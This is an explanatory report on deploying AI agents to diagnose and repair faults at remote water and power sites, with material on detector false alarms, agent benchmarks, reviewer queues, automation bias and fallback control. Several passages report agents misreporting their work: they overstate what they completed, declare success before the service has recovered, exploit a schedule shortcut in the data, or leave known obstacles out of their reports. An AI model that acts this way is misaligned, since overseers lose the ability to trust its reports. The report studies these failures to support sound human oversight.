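Suppose a site has ten faults a year and its detector checks for them once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. If it detects 95% of the faults, it raises 9.5 true alarms a year on average. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the 8,750 fault-free hours, that adds about 88 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is real.

With n faults among N judgements, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

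dn / (dn + f(N − n)).

Most alarms are false because normal hours outnumber faulty ones by 875 to one. For the same reason, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and detection stays at 95%, the site gets about nine false alarms a year, and roughly half of all its alarms are real. Achieving this requires a better model, because raising the threshold also lowers the detection rate. In the water main example, suppose that faults raise the average score without changing its spread. A detector that catches 95% of faults at a threshold of 2.33 will then catch only 81% at 3.09, so it will miss about two faults a year instead of one every two years.

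The detector could also wait for two high scores in a row. If the errors in successive hours were independent, this would cut false alarms to fewer than one a year, and the detector would still catch 90% of faults. In practice the errors are often related, since ice on a sensor at midnight is usually still there at one o'clock. Waiting also uses one of the four hours the settlement has before its mains begin to freeze.

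An operator comparing products should ask how many false alarms a site gets in a year. A vendor can quote a 1% false alarm rate for a detector that checks for faults every minute, which could mean more than 5,000 false alarms a year. Even with hourly checks, 20 sites would together send the operations centre nearly five false alarms a day.

### Machines the model has not seen

A fault detector that works well on one machine may do badly on another. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) tested this by giving AI agents data from some machines and two hours to write a program that recognises faults, estimates wear or predicts remaining life. They then ran the program on data from machines or operating conditions that the agent had never seen. The 24 public datasets covered equipment such as bearings, batteries, wind turbines and air-handling units.

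Each score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that the agent's program removed. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 43.0, and three other large models scored between 30.8 and 39.7. Nearly one in ten of Astra's programs did worse than the baseline. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, scored only 14.3 and 16.5. A site can download these models and run them on its own computers.

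Three methods for diagnosing bearing faults had reported accuracies of 99.7–99.9%. When Chen and colleagues had Astra rebuild the methods and tested them on bearings kept out of the training data, accuracy was 58–67%. All three misclassified inner-ring damage as outer-ring damage. The team could not obtain the original split between training and test data, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

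These results suggest that the example settlement could use a large model over the satellite link in summer to build a detector, then run the finished program in the plant without the link. One of Astra's programs, which estimates the wear of a cutting tool, needs a single processor and 256 MB of memory. However, the agents in the study worked from labelled examples from similar machines, and it is still unclear whether they can help where nobody has recorded any faults.

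Sending a good design to a weaker local model doesn't solve the problem either. With Astra's written designs, Qwen3.6 delivered a working program in 32% of runs, compared with 57% when it worked alone. Most of the failed runs with those designs ran out of time.

### A language model on top of a detector

A site could give the detector's output to a language model, which would combine it with other readings and explain the diagnosis to the operator. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy. Seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose among six diagnoses for each of 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. They did this first alone and then with the answer from a small statistical model that Kim had fitted for the task.

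The language models were right 64.7% of the time alone and 77.4% of the time when given the small model's answer. The small model alone was right 83.3% of the time. Accuracy would have been 92.8% if the right answer had been picked whenever either the language models or the small model had it.

Most of the lost accuracy came from the language model failing to adopt the small model's correct answers. In 295 cases the language model was wrong at first and the small model was right, and the language model stayed wrong in 140 of them. It switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases.

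Adding the language model made the diagnosis worse than that of the much simpler small model alone. The small model probably benefited from having learned from the same simulator, and a language model can use manuals and repair notes that a statistical model cannot. A screen at the settlement should show both diagnoses side by side, so that the operator can see when they disagree.

### Agents that investigate and repair

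An agent in a plant would have to look up the maintenance history, choose which readings to compare, name the fault and decide what to do next. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 tasks of this kind involving four chillers and two air-handling units. *PHMForge* (2026) contains 99 tasks in which agents must use specialised tools to predict equipment health and failures.

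Computer systems provide more evidence, because researchers can break and reset them thousands of times. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) tested AI agents on incidents in these systems. In a later version, *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), models look for the cause of an incident using recorded snapshots, so they cannot try a repair (Artificial Analysis, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*). In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents had to repair running systems.

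| Test | Date | Tasks | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha | 2025 | Computer incidents, among 102 scenarios of several kinds | Leading models of the time | 11.4% of reliability incidents resolved |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 141 maintenance tasks | GPT-4.1, the best of seven | 65% completed |
| *PHMForge* | April 2026 | 99 equipment-health tasks | Best combination of six models and three agent frameworks | 80.8% |
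| Clark and colleagues | May 2026 | 90 faults in running computer systems | Models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 38.1–72.6% diagnosed, 40.4–78.5% repaired |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | May 2026 | Causes of recorded computer incidents | Leading models | Below 50% |
| Fu and colleagues | October 2026 | 20 faults in running computer systems | GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten | 64.3% repaired |

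The 2025 results are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The tasks also differ too much for the rising scores to measure progress.

Agents have trouble with maintenance tasks that take several steps. Most of the remaining failures in *PHMForge* came from coordinating tools poorly or calling them in the wrong order. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes a 467-scenario version of AssetOpsBench in which failures were concentrated in counting records and connecting data from several sources. In the original AssetOpsBench, a small model handled 18 of 22 tasks about how equipment fails, but only 2 of 36 involving work orders.

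Sometimes an agent should report that it lacks the data to answer, as in one scenario where a user asks for a forecast of the energy use of a chiller that has been off all week. In about 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. On 15 extra tasks about compressor faults, the completion rate was only 26.7%.

Agents that repair systems often make the right fix and still fail. The agents that Fu and colleagues tested made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failed runs, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, often because it had made a further change that undid its repair. At the settlement, an agent could declare success too early, after starting the standby pump but while the far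 end of the main was still cooling.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a sound repair. Fu and colleagues cite another 2026 study, R2Act, in which 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still led to an invalid recovery action. They also cite a comparison on live databases, where human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system 17.9%. Those administrators were professionals, whereas the settlement's alternative to an AI system would often be a new operator on the telephone to a specialist, which is a lower standard.

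Clark and colleagues also added minor disturbances unrelated to the main fault, and these affected the agents' results. The agents did much worse on faults in hardware or operating systems than on faults in applications, and when there were several faults at once they tended to stop at a partial explanation. A winter storm at the settlement could cause all of these problems at once.

### Power grids in simulation

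The best-known tests of AI grid control are the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started. Entrants write a program that keeps a simulated grid running through changing demand and line failures by switching connections in substations or adjusting generators. In past competitions, the best programs kept the grid running in scenarios where doing nothing led to a blackout.

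Many entrants use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step t, it observes the state of the grid, sₜ, takes an action, aₜ, and receives a reward, R(sₜ, aₜ). It learns to maximise the expected total reward over H steps:

J = E[R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H)]

The expectation depends on how the grid responds to each action, which the simulator supplies during training. Suppose the settlement's diesel generator takes 40 seconds to start in deep cold, but the simulator assumes 10. The program may learn to let the battery run too low before starting the generator, and its score in the simulator will still be excellent.

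*AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for AI programs in AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic. It is a position paper that sets out research directions and simulators rather than test results. It notes that programs facing real problems usually observe only part of the system's state. For example, a battery controller estimates the battery's charge from voltage and current, and the estimate may be wrong.

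Competition scores would be weak evidence of how well an AI would run the settlement's grid, even if the simulators were perfect. L2RPN programs gain much of their advantage by rerouting power through a large network. A village with one power station and a few lines has almost no alternative routes, and its main decisions are when to start a generator and whose power to cut first.

### From the test to a remote plant

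Good fault records are rare. Patel and colleagues examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with work orders or other operational context. If the settlement's circulation pump fails once every three years, recording ten failures will take 30 years. Twenty such sites could together record ten in 18 months, but their pumps will differ in age and make, so a model will again be used on machines that weren't in its training data. An old controller may store no history, so somebody would have to install a recorder and collect data for a winter before training can begin.

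Laboratories can make up for missing fault data by damaging parts deliberately. Chen and colleagues point out that one of the most widely used bearing datasets records artificial damage on a handful of bearings. A pump that has moved silty water for 20 years may fail differently.

A model can also learn patterns in how people collected the data instead of signs of a fault. In one of the 24 datasets, researchers had introduced faults into every air-handling unit on the same schedule, so the time of day and date were enough to predict them. Most of the large models' agents used this pattern. When Chen and colleagues shifted the clocks by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. Testing on unseen units had not exposed the problem, because those units followed the same schedule. The settlement's October pump tests could cause the same problem. If all 20 sites stop their pumps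 on the same afternoon, a model trained on the records may learn to identify stopped pumps by the date.

A faulty sensor can hide a fault in the equipment it monitors. If the temperature sensor on the water main sticks at 6°C, the score may stay near zero all night while the pipe freezes. A second sensor helps unless the same ice or power cut disables both. Kiana's water system froze and its remote monitoring failed in the same incident.

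Extreme weather can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the detector learned from a mild winter and its usual error doubles at −45°C. The threshold, set at 2.33 times the original error, is then only 1.16 times the new one, and about 12% of normal readings cause false alarms. A five-day cold spell would produce about 15 of them, as many as two ordinary months. Real faults are also more likely in such weather, so the operator cannot simply switch the detector off.

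Combinations of failures may be the hardest to learn because each one is so rare. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that an AI system facing new conditions may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They base this on earlier research and report no measurements of their own. Their argument is consistent with the trouble agents had when computer systems had several faults at once.

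### Vendors' claims and field trials

None of these measurements comes from a controlled trial in a working water plant, power station or telephone network. The closest is from Patel and colleagues, who report more than 90% correctness on 42 maintenance scenarios from a live industrial deployment. Most of these researchers work for IBM, which sells maintenance software. A domain expert checked whether the answers were correct, but that doesn't show whether the plant had fewer breakdowns than a similar plant without the system.

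Evidence from power stations is weaker still. In *Feasibility Study of the Remote Operation Centre (ROC) for Autonomous Power Plants*, Ibraheem (2025) presents platforms from Wärtsilä and ABB as signs that industry already uses such centres, but relies on the companies' own material. Her own design was tested in a university laboratory in Finland. The settlement's operations centre would need full verification of the AI components and supervision of several plants at once, both of which she leaves to future work.

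In telecommunications, Fu and colleagues mention OperAID, a three-task benchmark from 2026 in which agents repair faults in a running 5G core, the central part of a mobile network. A village telephone system with a satellite dish and ageing batteries can also fail in other ways.

A field trial could install the AI system at ten of the 20 sites, chosen at random, and compare them with the other ten over at least one winter. It would have to count minor events such as false alarms, cold mains and short outages, because catastrophic failures are too rare to compare. Alaska's program recorded no catastrophic failures from poor operation or maintenance in the year to September 2025, so a trial there that year could not have shown any benefit if it had counted only those failures.

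## How many sites one person can oversee, and how well

AI systems make mistakes in diagnosis and repair, and people have to catch those mistakes before they do damage. Oversight capacity is the number of AI decisions that the available people can review competently in the time they have. At the example settlement, the local operator can review some decisions but is sometimes asleep, ill or away. The rest go to the one person on duty at the operations centre, who also watches 19 other sites.

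### Fan-out

Research on teams of robots offers a quick estimate of how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide the time a robot stays usefully active after an instruction by the time a person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

A driver has to steer a car for as long as it moves, so the fan-out of a car is one. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so its fan-out is very high.

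Suppose each of the 20 sites sends the operations centre one request every ten hours, and each request takes 12 minutes to review. These figures are invented, like the others for the settlement. One person could review 50 requests in ten hours, and so could apparently oversee 50 sites.

Olsen and Wood tested their estimate on groups of eight people who raced for cash prizes, steering simulated robots through mazes. Each person kept an average of 1.5 robots busy when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around it. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, raised the effort per robot by 25% to 46%. A badly designed display could therefore substantially reduce an operations centre's capacity.

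Interaction time also includes noticing which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing, as well as solving the problem. Noticing and remembering probably take longer when there are more robots. Similarly, a reviewer who has just dealt with a frozen intake in one village has to recall how the pumps are connected in the next village before judging a proposal there.

People who don't trust a system to run alone can oversee even fewer sites. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person believes it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many robots one person can oversee, and people who step in early never reach that limit. The two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* instead finds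 that the largest manageable team is never smaller than fan-out, but its result comes from mathematics and simulation. For a real operations centre, it seems safer to treat 50 sites as a ceiling.

### One reviewer and a queue

With 50 sites, the reviewer would be busy every minute and could keep up only if each request arrived just as the last one ended. Faults occur at random, so some requests have to wait.

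Suppose requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour, and one reviewer takes them in order and can complete μ an hour. Review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The reviewer is then busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average wait before a review begins is

W = ρ / (μ − λ).

The 20 sites together send two requests an hour. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes for each can complete five an hour, so the reviewer is busy 40% of the time. The average wait before review starts is 0.4 / (5 − 2) hours, or 8 minutes. With the 12-minute review, the average time from request to answer is 20 minutes, which is the quiet-day figure in the earlier rule for acting or waiting.

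| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait before review | Answers that take over 30 minutes | Answers that take over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 8 minutes | 22% | Almost none |
| 3 | 60% | 18 minutes | 37% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 80% | 48 minutes | 61% | 2% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 1.8 hours | 78% | 14% |
| 4.8 | 96% | 4.8 hours | 90% | 45% |
| 6 | Always | Grows without limit | Eventually all | Eventually all |

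As the reviewer's workload rises down the table, the wait grows faster and faster. Going from three requests an hour to four adds half an hour to the wait, while going from 4.5 to 4.8 adds three hours. If a manager added another 20 sites because the reviewer was idle for 60% of the shift, the wait on an ordinary day would be six times as long, and the centre would have almost no spare capacity for a bad day.

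Even at two requests an hour, more than a fifth of answers take over half an hour. When its battery runs low, the settlement has only 30 minutes to cut power to some buildings, so it cannot rely on the operations centre to make that decision, whatever the weather.

A few long cases can lengthen waits as much as a higher request rate. If one request in twenty takes two hours and the rest take about six minutes, the average time per request is still 12 minutes, but the average wait rises from 8 minutes to 21. A difficult generator fault in one village can hold up simple questions from all the others.

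The 4.8-hour wait is a long-run average that would take weeks of steady demand to reach. If the centre starts with an empty queue, the wait after one day at that rate is about two hours. At six requests an hour, though, the reviewer falls another 12 minutes behind every hour. After a ten-hour storm, about ten requests are still waiting, and clearing them takes more than three hours even if demand returns to normal immediately.

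### Why requests arrive together

The formula assumes that requests are independent of one another, which is roughly true of those caused by worn bearings and blocked filters. But a storm hits many sites on the same night. If all 20 sites run the same AI model, its outputs will probably be uncertain in the same conditions everywhere, such as when there is ice on a sensor. If a satellite link drops out for an hour, that hour's requests all arrive at once when it reconnects. At the cold-weather rate worked out earlier, false alarms would add another 2.5 requests an hour.

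Suppose a cold front makes each of the 20 sites send one request at the same moment. The sites ordinarily send that many over ten hours. One person who spends 12 minutes on each request answers the last site after four hours, just as its water mains begin to freeze. If each site sends two requests, half of the 40 answers arrive too late.

Something similar happened to driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests came in "a concentrated spike". A backlog formed, and cars waiting for responses added to the congestion.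 Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

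Waymo's remote workers answer requests, as the reviewer at the operations centre does, and don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 of them are on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough on a normal day, but if all 70 had been free to help the 1,500 stalled cars, each would still have had about 21.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to discuss the ratio of remote workers to vehicles or say when the company would add capacity. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry has disclosed how often its remote workers intervene. Without knowing how often vehicles request help, nobody outside a company can work out how close its remote workers are to being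 overloaded. A village utility that buys remote supervision should ask for the rate of requests, both on average and on the worst day.

A self-driving car can usually keep its passengers safe by stopping, even if it blocks the road, but a water plant in deep cold has no equally safe way to wait. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter standards of remote assistance than one with a human backup. By the same reasoning, a settlement whose operator is away should move up the queue for remote help, which requires the operations centre to know about the absence.

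### Limits from alarm management

Control rooms had trouble with floods of messages long before AI. In July 1994, lightning disrupted the process at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes several hours in which alarms sounded every two or three seconds while the operators missed liquid building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes before the vessel overfilled and the plant exploded, two operators faced 275 alarms.

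Industry guidance now sets limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The best known are in the American standard ISA-18.2 and in Publication 191, *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out the targets side by side. In steady conditions, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time counts as poor. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood, which lasts until the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

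Many plants have far exceeded these limits. The power sector averaged 2,000 alarms a day against a recommended 144, with peaks of 350 in ten minutes against a recommended 10 (Energy Institute, 2011).

The settlement's operations centre cannot simply adopt the numbers. The IChemE targets are meant for large process plants with central control rooms, and smaller plants have to adjust them. Reviewing a proposed repair also takes longer than handling most alarms. Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, more than twice the five requests an hour that the reviewer can complete. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, gives a principle that applies better, which is that operators need enough time to carry out the response to an alarm before conditions get worse. A request does not meet this standard if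 it will probably wait longer than the time to harm.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments at Louisiana State University that measured how fast people can handle alarms. In the first, students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at every rate up to ten alarms in ten minutes, and more slowly at 20. In the second, professional refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at higher rates. They took 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, and a queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes. The professionals were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms, although the two groups had performed about equally at ten. A manager may therefore be unable to tell from reviewers' work on quiet days which of them will cope with a surge of alarms.

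The participants only handled alarms, so real operators, who have other duties, would reach their limit sooner. The professionals also stayed fast on important alarms by spending less time on minor ones. That is sensible if the alarms are prioritized correctly, but an AI system that misdiagnoses a serious fault may label it as minor.

### Checking less to keep up

A reviewer at the operations centre can do the same thing. When six requests arrive every hour, spending six minutes on each instead of 12 cuts the average wait to 9 minutes. The night will look excellent in the centre's log, which won't record that the reviewer stopped comparing the AI's diagnosis with the temperature readings.

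Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A good AI system can encourage this because its mistakes are rare. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who gets 16 requests in an eight-hour shift sees one wrong proposal about every two shifts. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore appear to be judging well for days at a time.

The effect on accuracy depends on the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer catches. Call this share c, and suppose the reviewer corrects every mistake they catch and never rejects a good proposal. If the AI is right with probability p, the accuracy after review is

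q = p + (1 − p)c.

The earlier rule for acting or waiting assumed that the person reviewing the AI's decisions is right 99% of the time. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the reviewer has to catch two of every three mistakes to reach that figure. If they catch only one in five, their accuracy, q, falls to 97.6%. On a quiet day, the largest mistake worth risking to avoid the wait then rises from 17 hours of outage to about 56, so the rule would let the AI act without waiting in more cases only because its reviewer had become careless.

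On quiet shifts, the problem is keeping attention on the screen. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An audible request will bring the reviewer back to the screen, but only for faults the AI has noticed. If the AI misses that a water main is cooling, it sends no request, and the operations centre finds the fault only if someone is still looking at the readings.

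*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep getting requests for permission stop looking closely at what they are approving. It argues more broadly that supervising an AI agent erodes the attention and skill that supervision needs. It is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers supervising coding agents. A developer can often undo a bad change, but someone reviewing a pump restart has less time and may never have seen the equipment.

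Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. People also can't adapt unless they find out when they were wrong. A reviewer who approves a repair at 3 a.m. and goes home at 6 a.m. may never hear that the pipe froze at noon. Sending every reviewer a short note on what happened after each approval would help and take little effort.

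Careless approvals can also affect the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer treats approvals as signs of success and trains on them, the AI may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect. The operations centre could avoid much of this risk by having the supplier train the AI on results, such as whether the water warmed up again, instead of on approvals.

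All of this is likely to be worse in a storm. Sharma and Pursiainen cite research showing that people under stress in a crisis make more misjudgements, attend to fewer things and tolerate less complexity. A law that requires a human overseer doesn't remove these limits. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the European Union's oversight rules poorly suited to AI agents.

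### Losing the skill to take over

The local operator has to run the plant by hand when the AI is wrong or switched off. Bainbridge writes that in process control, an experienced operator changes a setting with few actions and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Skills like this deteriorate without use. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

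The clearest measurement of skill loss after people began using AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared procedures that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

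The doctors were not randomly assigned to use the AI, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain part of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill this way. The percentage is not a reliable guide for plant operators, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different task from restarting a boiler. The doctors also still carried out every procedure themselves and averaged 76 without AI over the six months. An operator whose AI system handles every routine fault would get far less practice, perhaps taking over by hand twice in a winter.

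AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. They compared only six doctors, using past records, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, think people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skill to do it alone.

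This disagreement matters more for remote villages than the Polish result does. Where operators change as frequently as they do in Alaska's villages, a skilled one will often leave before their skills fade, and the replacement will learn the plant with the AI already running it. The new operator might learn a good deal from an AI that explains each repair while they carry it out, but probably not from one that completes the repair overnight and files a report.

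### Fewer requests, in a better order

Reducing the number of requests brings the largest calculated gain. If requests fall from six an hour to three, a queue that would never clear becomes a wait of 18 minutes. Agreeing in summer on a few actions the AI may take without asking reduces the number of requests. Waymo made a similar change by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they ask less often before crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. It announced the change within days of the blackout, before it could have measured the effect in another large outage.

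Alarm engineers usually start with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and needlessly. According to the IChemE guidance, fixing these should bring a large improvement for little effort. At the operations centre, a bad actor might be one faulty sensor that triggers a request every night. But when a request disappears because the AI has stopped sending it, nobody checks that decision beforehand.

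Some experimental evidence supports grouping alarms by priority. In the first Louisiana experiment, students who saw 20 alarms in ten minutes responded faster when the display grouped the alarms this way. The professionals gained less from grouping, though 80% of them preferred it. They had seen far fewer top-priority alarms than the students, so the two results are hard to compare.

A reviewer could save more time by grouping requests that share a cause. If one cold front has stopped circulation pumps at 12 sites, reviewing them together might take 40 minutes instead of 2 hours 24 minutes, but a wrong decision would then affect 12 villages at once. To reduce that risk, the reviewer could approve the repair at one site, wait a few minutes to see if the flow returns, and only then approve the other 11.

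The order in which a person handles requests also matters. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which robots surveyed an area much faster when software chose the order of requests than when people took them as they came. In a village, the requests where delay would cause harm soonest should come first. If 20 requests arrive at once, and five concern failed heating while the rest can wait until morning, the overseer can answer all five within an hour by taking them first.

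Requests can also depend on one another. During the San Francisco blackout, some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS points out that remote assistance has trouble with this when it treats each vehicle separately. Likewise, an operator should handle a settlement's request about its generator before the one about its pump, because the pump cannot start without power.

### Sharing reviewers between regions

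Suppose two regions, each with 20 sites and one reviewer, put their requests into a single queue. By the standard formula for a queue with two servers, the average wait on a quiet day falls from 8 minutes to about 2. If a storm then raises one region to six requests an hour while the other stays at two, the average wait in the shared queue is about 21 minutes, whereas the first region's queue would never clear if its reviewer worked alone.

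The regions should be far enough apart that one storm seldom covers both. If each region sends six requests an hour, the two reviewers receive 12 but can complete only 10.

Sharing also depends on each reviewer knowing the other region's plants. If a review takes 18 minutes instead of 12 at an unfamiliar plant, and half of all requests go to the reviewer who doesn't know the site, the average review takes 15 minutes. The pair can then complete only eight requests an hour. Requests arrive at that same rate during the storm, so the queue grows again. Standard equipment, up-to-date drawings and a few visits each summer may determine whether sharing works.

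### Practice by hand

Bainbridge suggests having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI. Neither reports testing this with people who supervise AI systems. The Polish study supports the concern that people lose skills when they rely on AI, but it doesn't test how much practice would prevent the loss.

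At the example settlement, the operator and the helper could run the water plant by hand on one mild day each month. The AI would record what they do but be unable to act, while the boiler's cut-out and other safety devices stayed in service. An operator who started in May would get several practice days before the first deep cold. A beginner may close the wrong valve, so a specialist should be on the telephone for the first few sessions.

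Drills test whether people can take over without warning. Someone could switch off the AI and the main circulation pump on an October afternoon, and time how long the operator takes to notice, find the cause and restore the flow. If that takes three hours in daylight, a limit of four hours leaves little margin for a January night. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for simulation-based training and exercises. Bainbridge warns that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so drills should sometimes leave out the written procedure and make the operator work from the readings.

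The operations centre needs a drill for surges. A trainer could replay 20 recorded requests in one afternoon, some with a wrong diagnosis, and count how many the reviewer answers correctly within four hours. If the reviewer answers 12 correctly, the centre should plan for 12 rather than the number calculated from the assumed review time.

Planted errors can measure attention between drills. Mitchell and colleagues propose slipping known mistakes into an agent's output to see if the reviewer catches them. With one planted error a shift, a reviewer who caught 24 of 30 would have an estimated catch rate of 80%, though the true rate could be between about 61% and 92%. The software must make it impossible for planted errors to reach real equipment, and the centre should stop planting them during a storm. Reviewers should also know about the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring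 is workplace surveillance, and a manager could misuse the results to judge staff.

Rotating reviewers between desk and plant work could limit fatigue and keep them familiar with real plants. Covering one desk day and night takes about five people, and each could spend two weeks a year working beside a village operator. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between supervised and unaided work, but give no figures for how much this improves reviews. A village with one operator and a part-time helper has almost nobody to rotate, so running the plant manually each month matters more there.

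Practice takes working hours every month, and in a year when little goes wrong it may seem to have achieved nothing. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the automated systems that least often need people to intervene may need the most spending on operator training.

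## Detecting AI failure and falling back to simpler control

A local operator who has practised running the plant by hand still has to know when to take over, and the AI system may be an unreliable source of that information. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models it released in November 2026 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The plant therefore needs ways to detect failures without relying on the AI.

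### Failures and their detectors

The table lists seven ways an AI system could fail at the example settlement, with a detector for each. The settlement, examples and figures are invented.

| Failure | Example | Detector that does not use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The AI's computer freezes | A timer in the PLC runs out |
| Delay | A pump command arrives ten minutes late | The PLC rejects replies to old readings |
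| Confident wrong diagnosis | The AI blames a heater when a valve is stuck | Flow or temperature does not recover in the expected time |
| Slow drift | Predictions get worse after a pump replacement | Weekly comparison of predictions with measurements |
| Acting on a broken sensor | A temperature sensor sticks at 15°C | A second sensor, and fixed rules about how fast the plant can cool |
| Exceeding its authority | The AI tries to change the disinfectant dose | A separate controller refuses the command and logs it |
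| The same error at many sites | A model update stops pumps in 20 villages | A counter at the operations centre shows many sites taking the same action |

A single check can detect both missing and late replies from the AI. The PLC attaches a new number to each set of readings, and the AI has to return that number with its reply. If the PLC receives no recent number for three minutes, it ignores the AI and takes over. The check also catches a program that has stopped receiving readings but still sends a signal that it is running.

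The numbers can't show when an AI is running normally but has wrongly decided to do nothing. Sharma and Pursiainen call this an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, in which the system acts inappropriately. An operator looking at the screen will find it hard to tell an omission from a night when no action is needed. The plant should therefore keep its ordinary low-temperature alarm, with its own sensor, after the AI is installed.

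When the AI is confident in a wrong diagnosis, the error shows up only in the results of its actions. The two-minute limit on the standby pump relies on those results, so the PLC can stop the pump without knowing the real fault. But the limit takes effect after the AI has acted, so it protects the plant only if a wrong action does little harm in those two minutes.

Drift is too small to see in any one reading. Suppose the AI's hourly temperature predictions are usually off by 0.5°C in either direction, and they begin to run 0.2°C too high on average. The average of 100 independent errors would normally lie within 0.1°C of zero, so an average of 0.2°C is a clear sign of drift. A hundred hourly readings take about four days to collect, but errors in neighbouring hours are related, so collecting enough evidence may take weeks. The operations centre could also replay the same 30 recorded faults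 to the AI every month and count how many it still diagnoses correctly.

A simple temperature check can reveal a broken sensor. With the boiler off and −30°C outside, the settlement's water plant should cool by about 1.1°C in the first hour. If the sensor still shows 15°C by then, it is probably faulty. A PLC can run this check without any AI.

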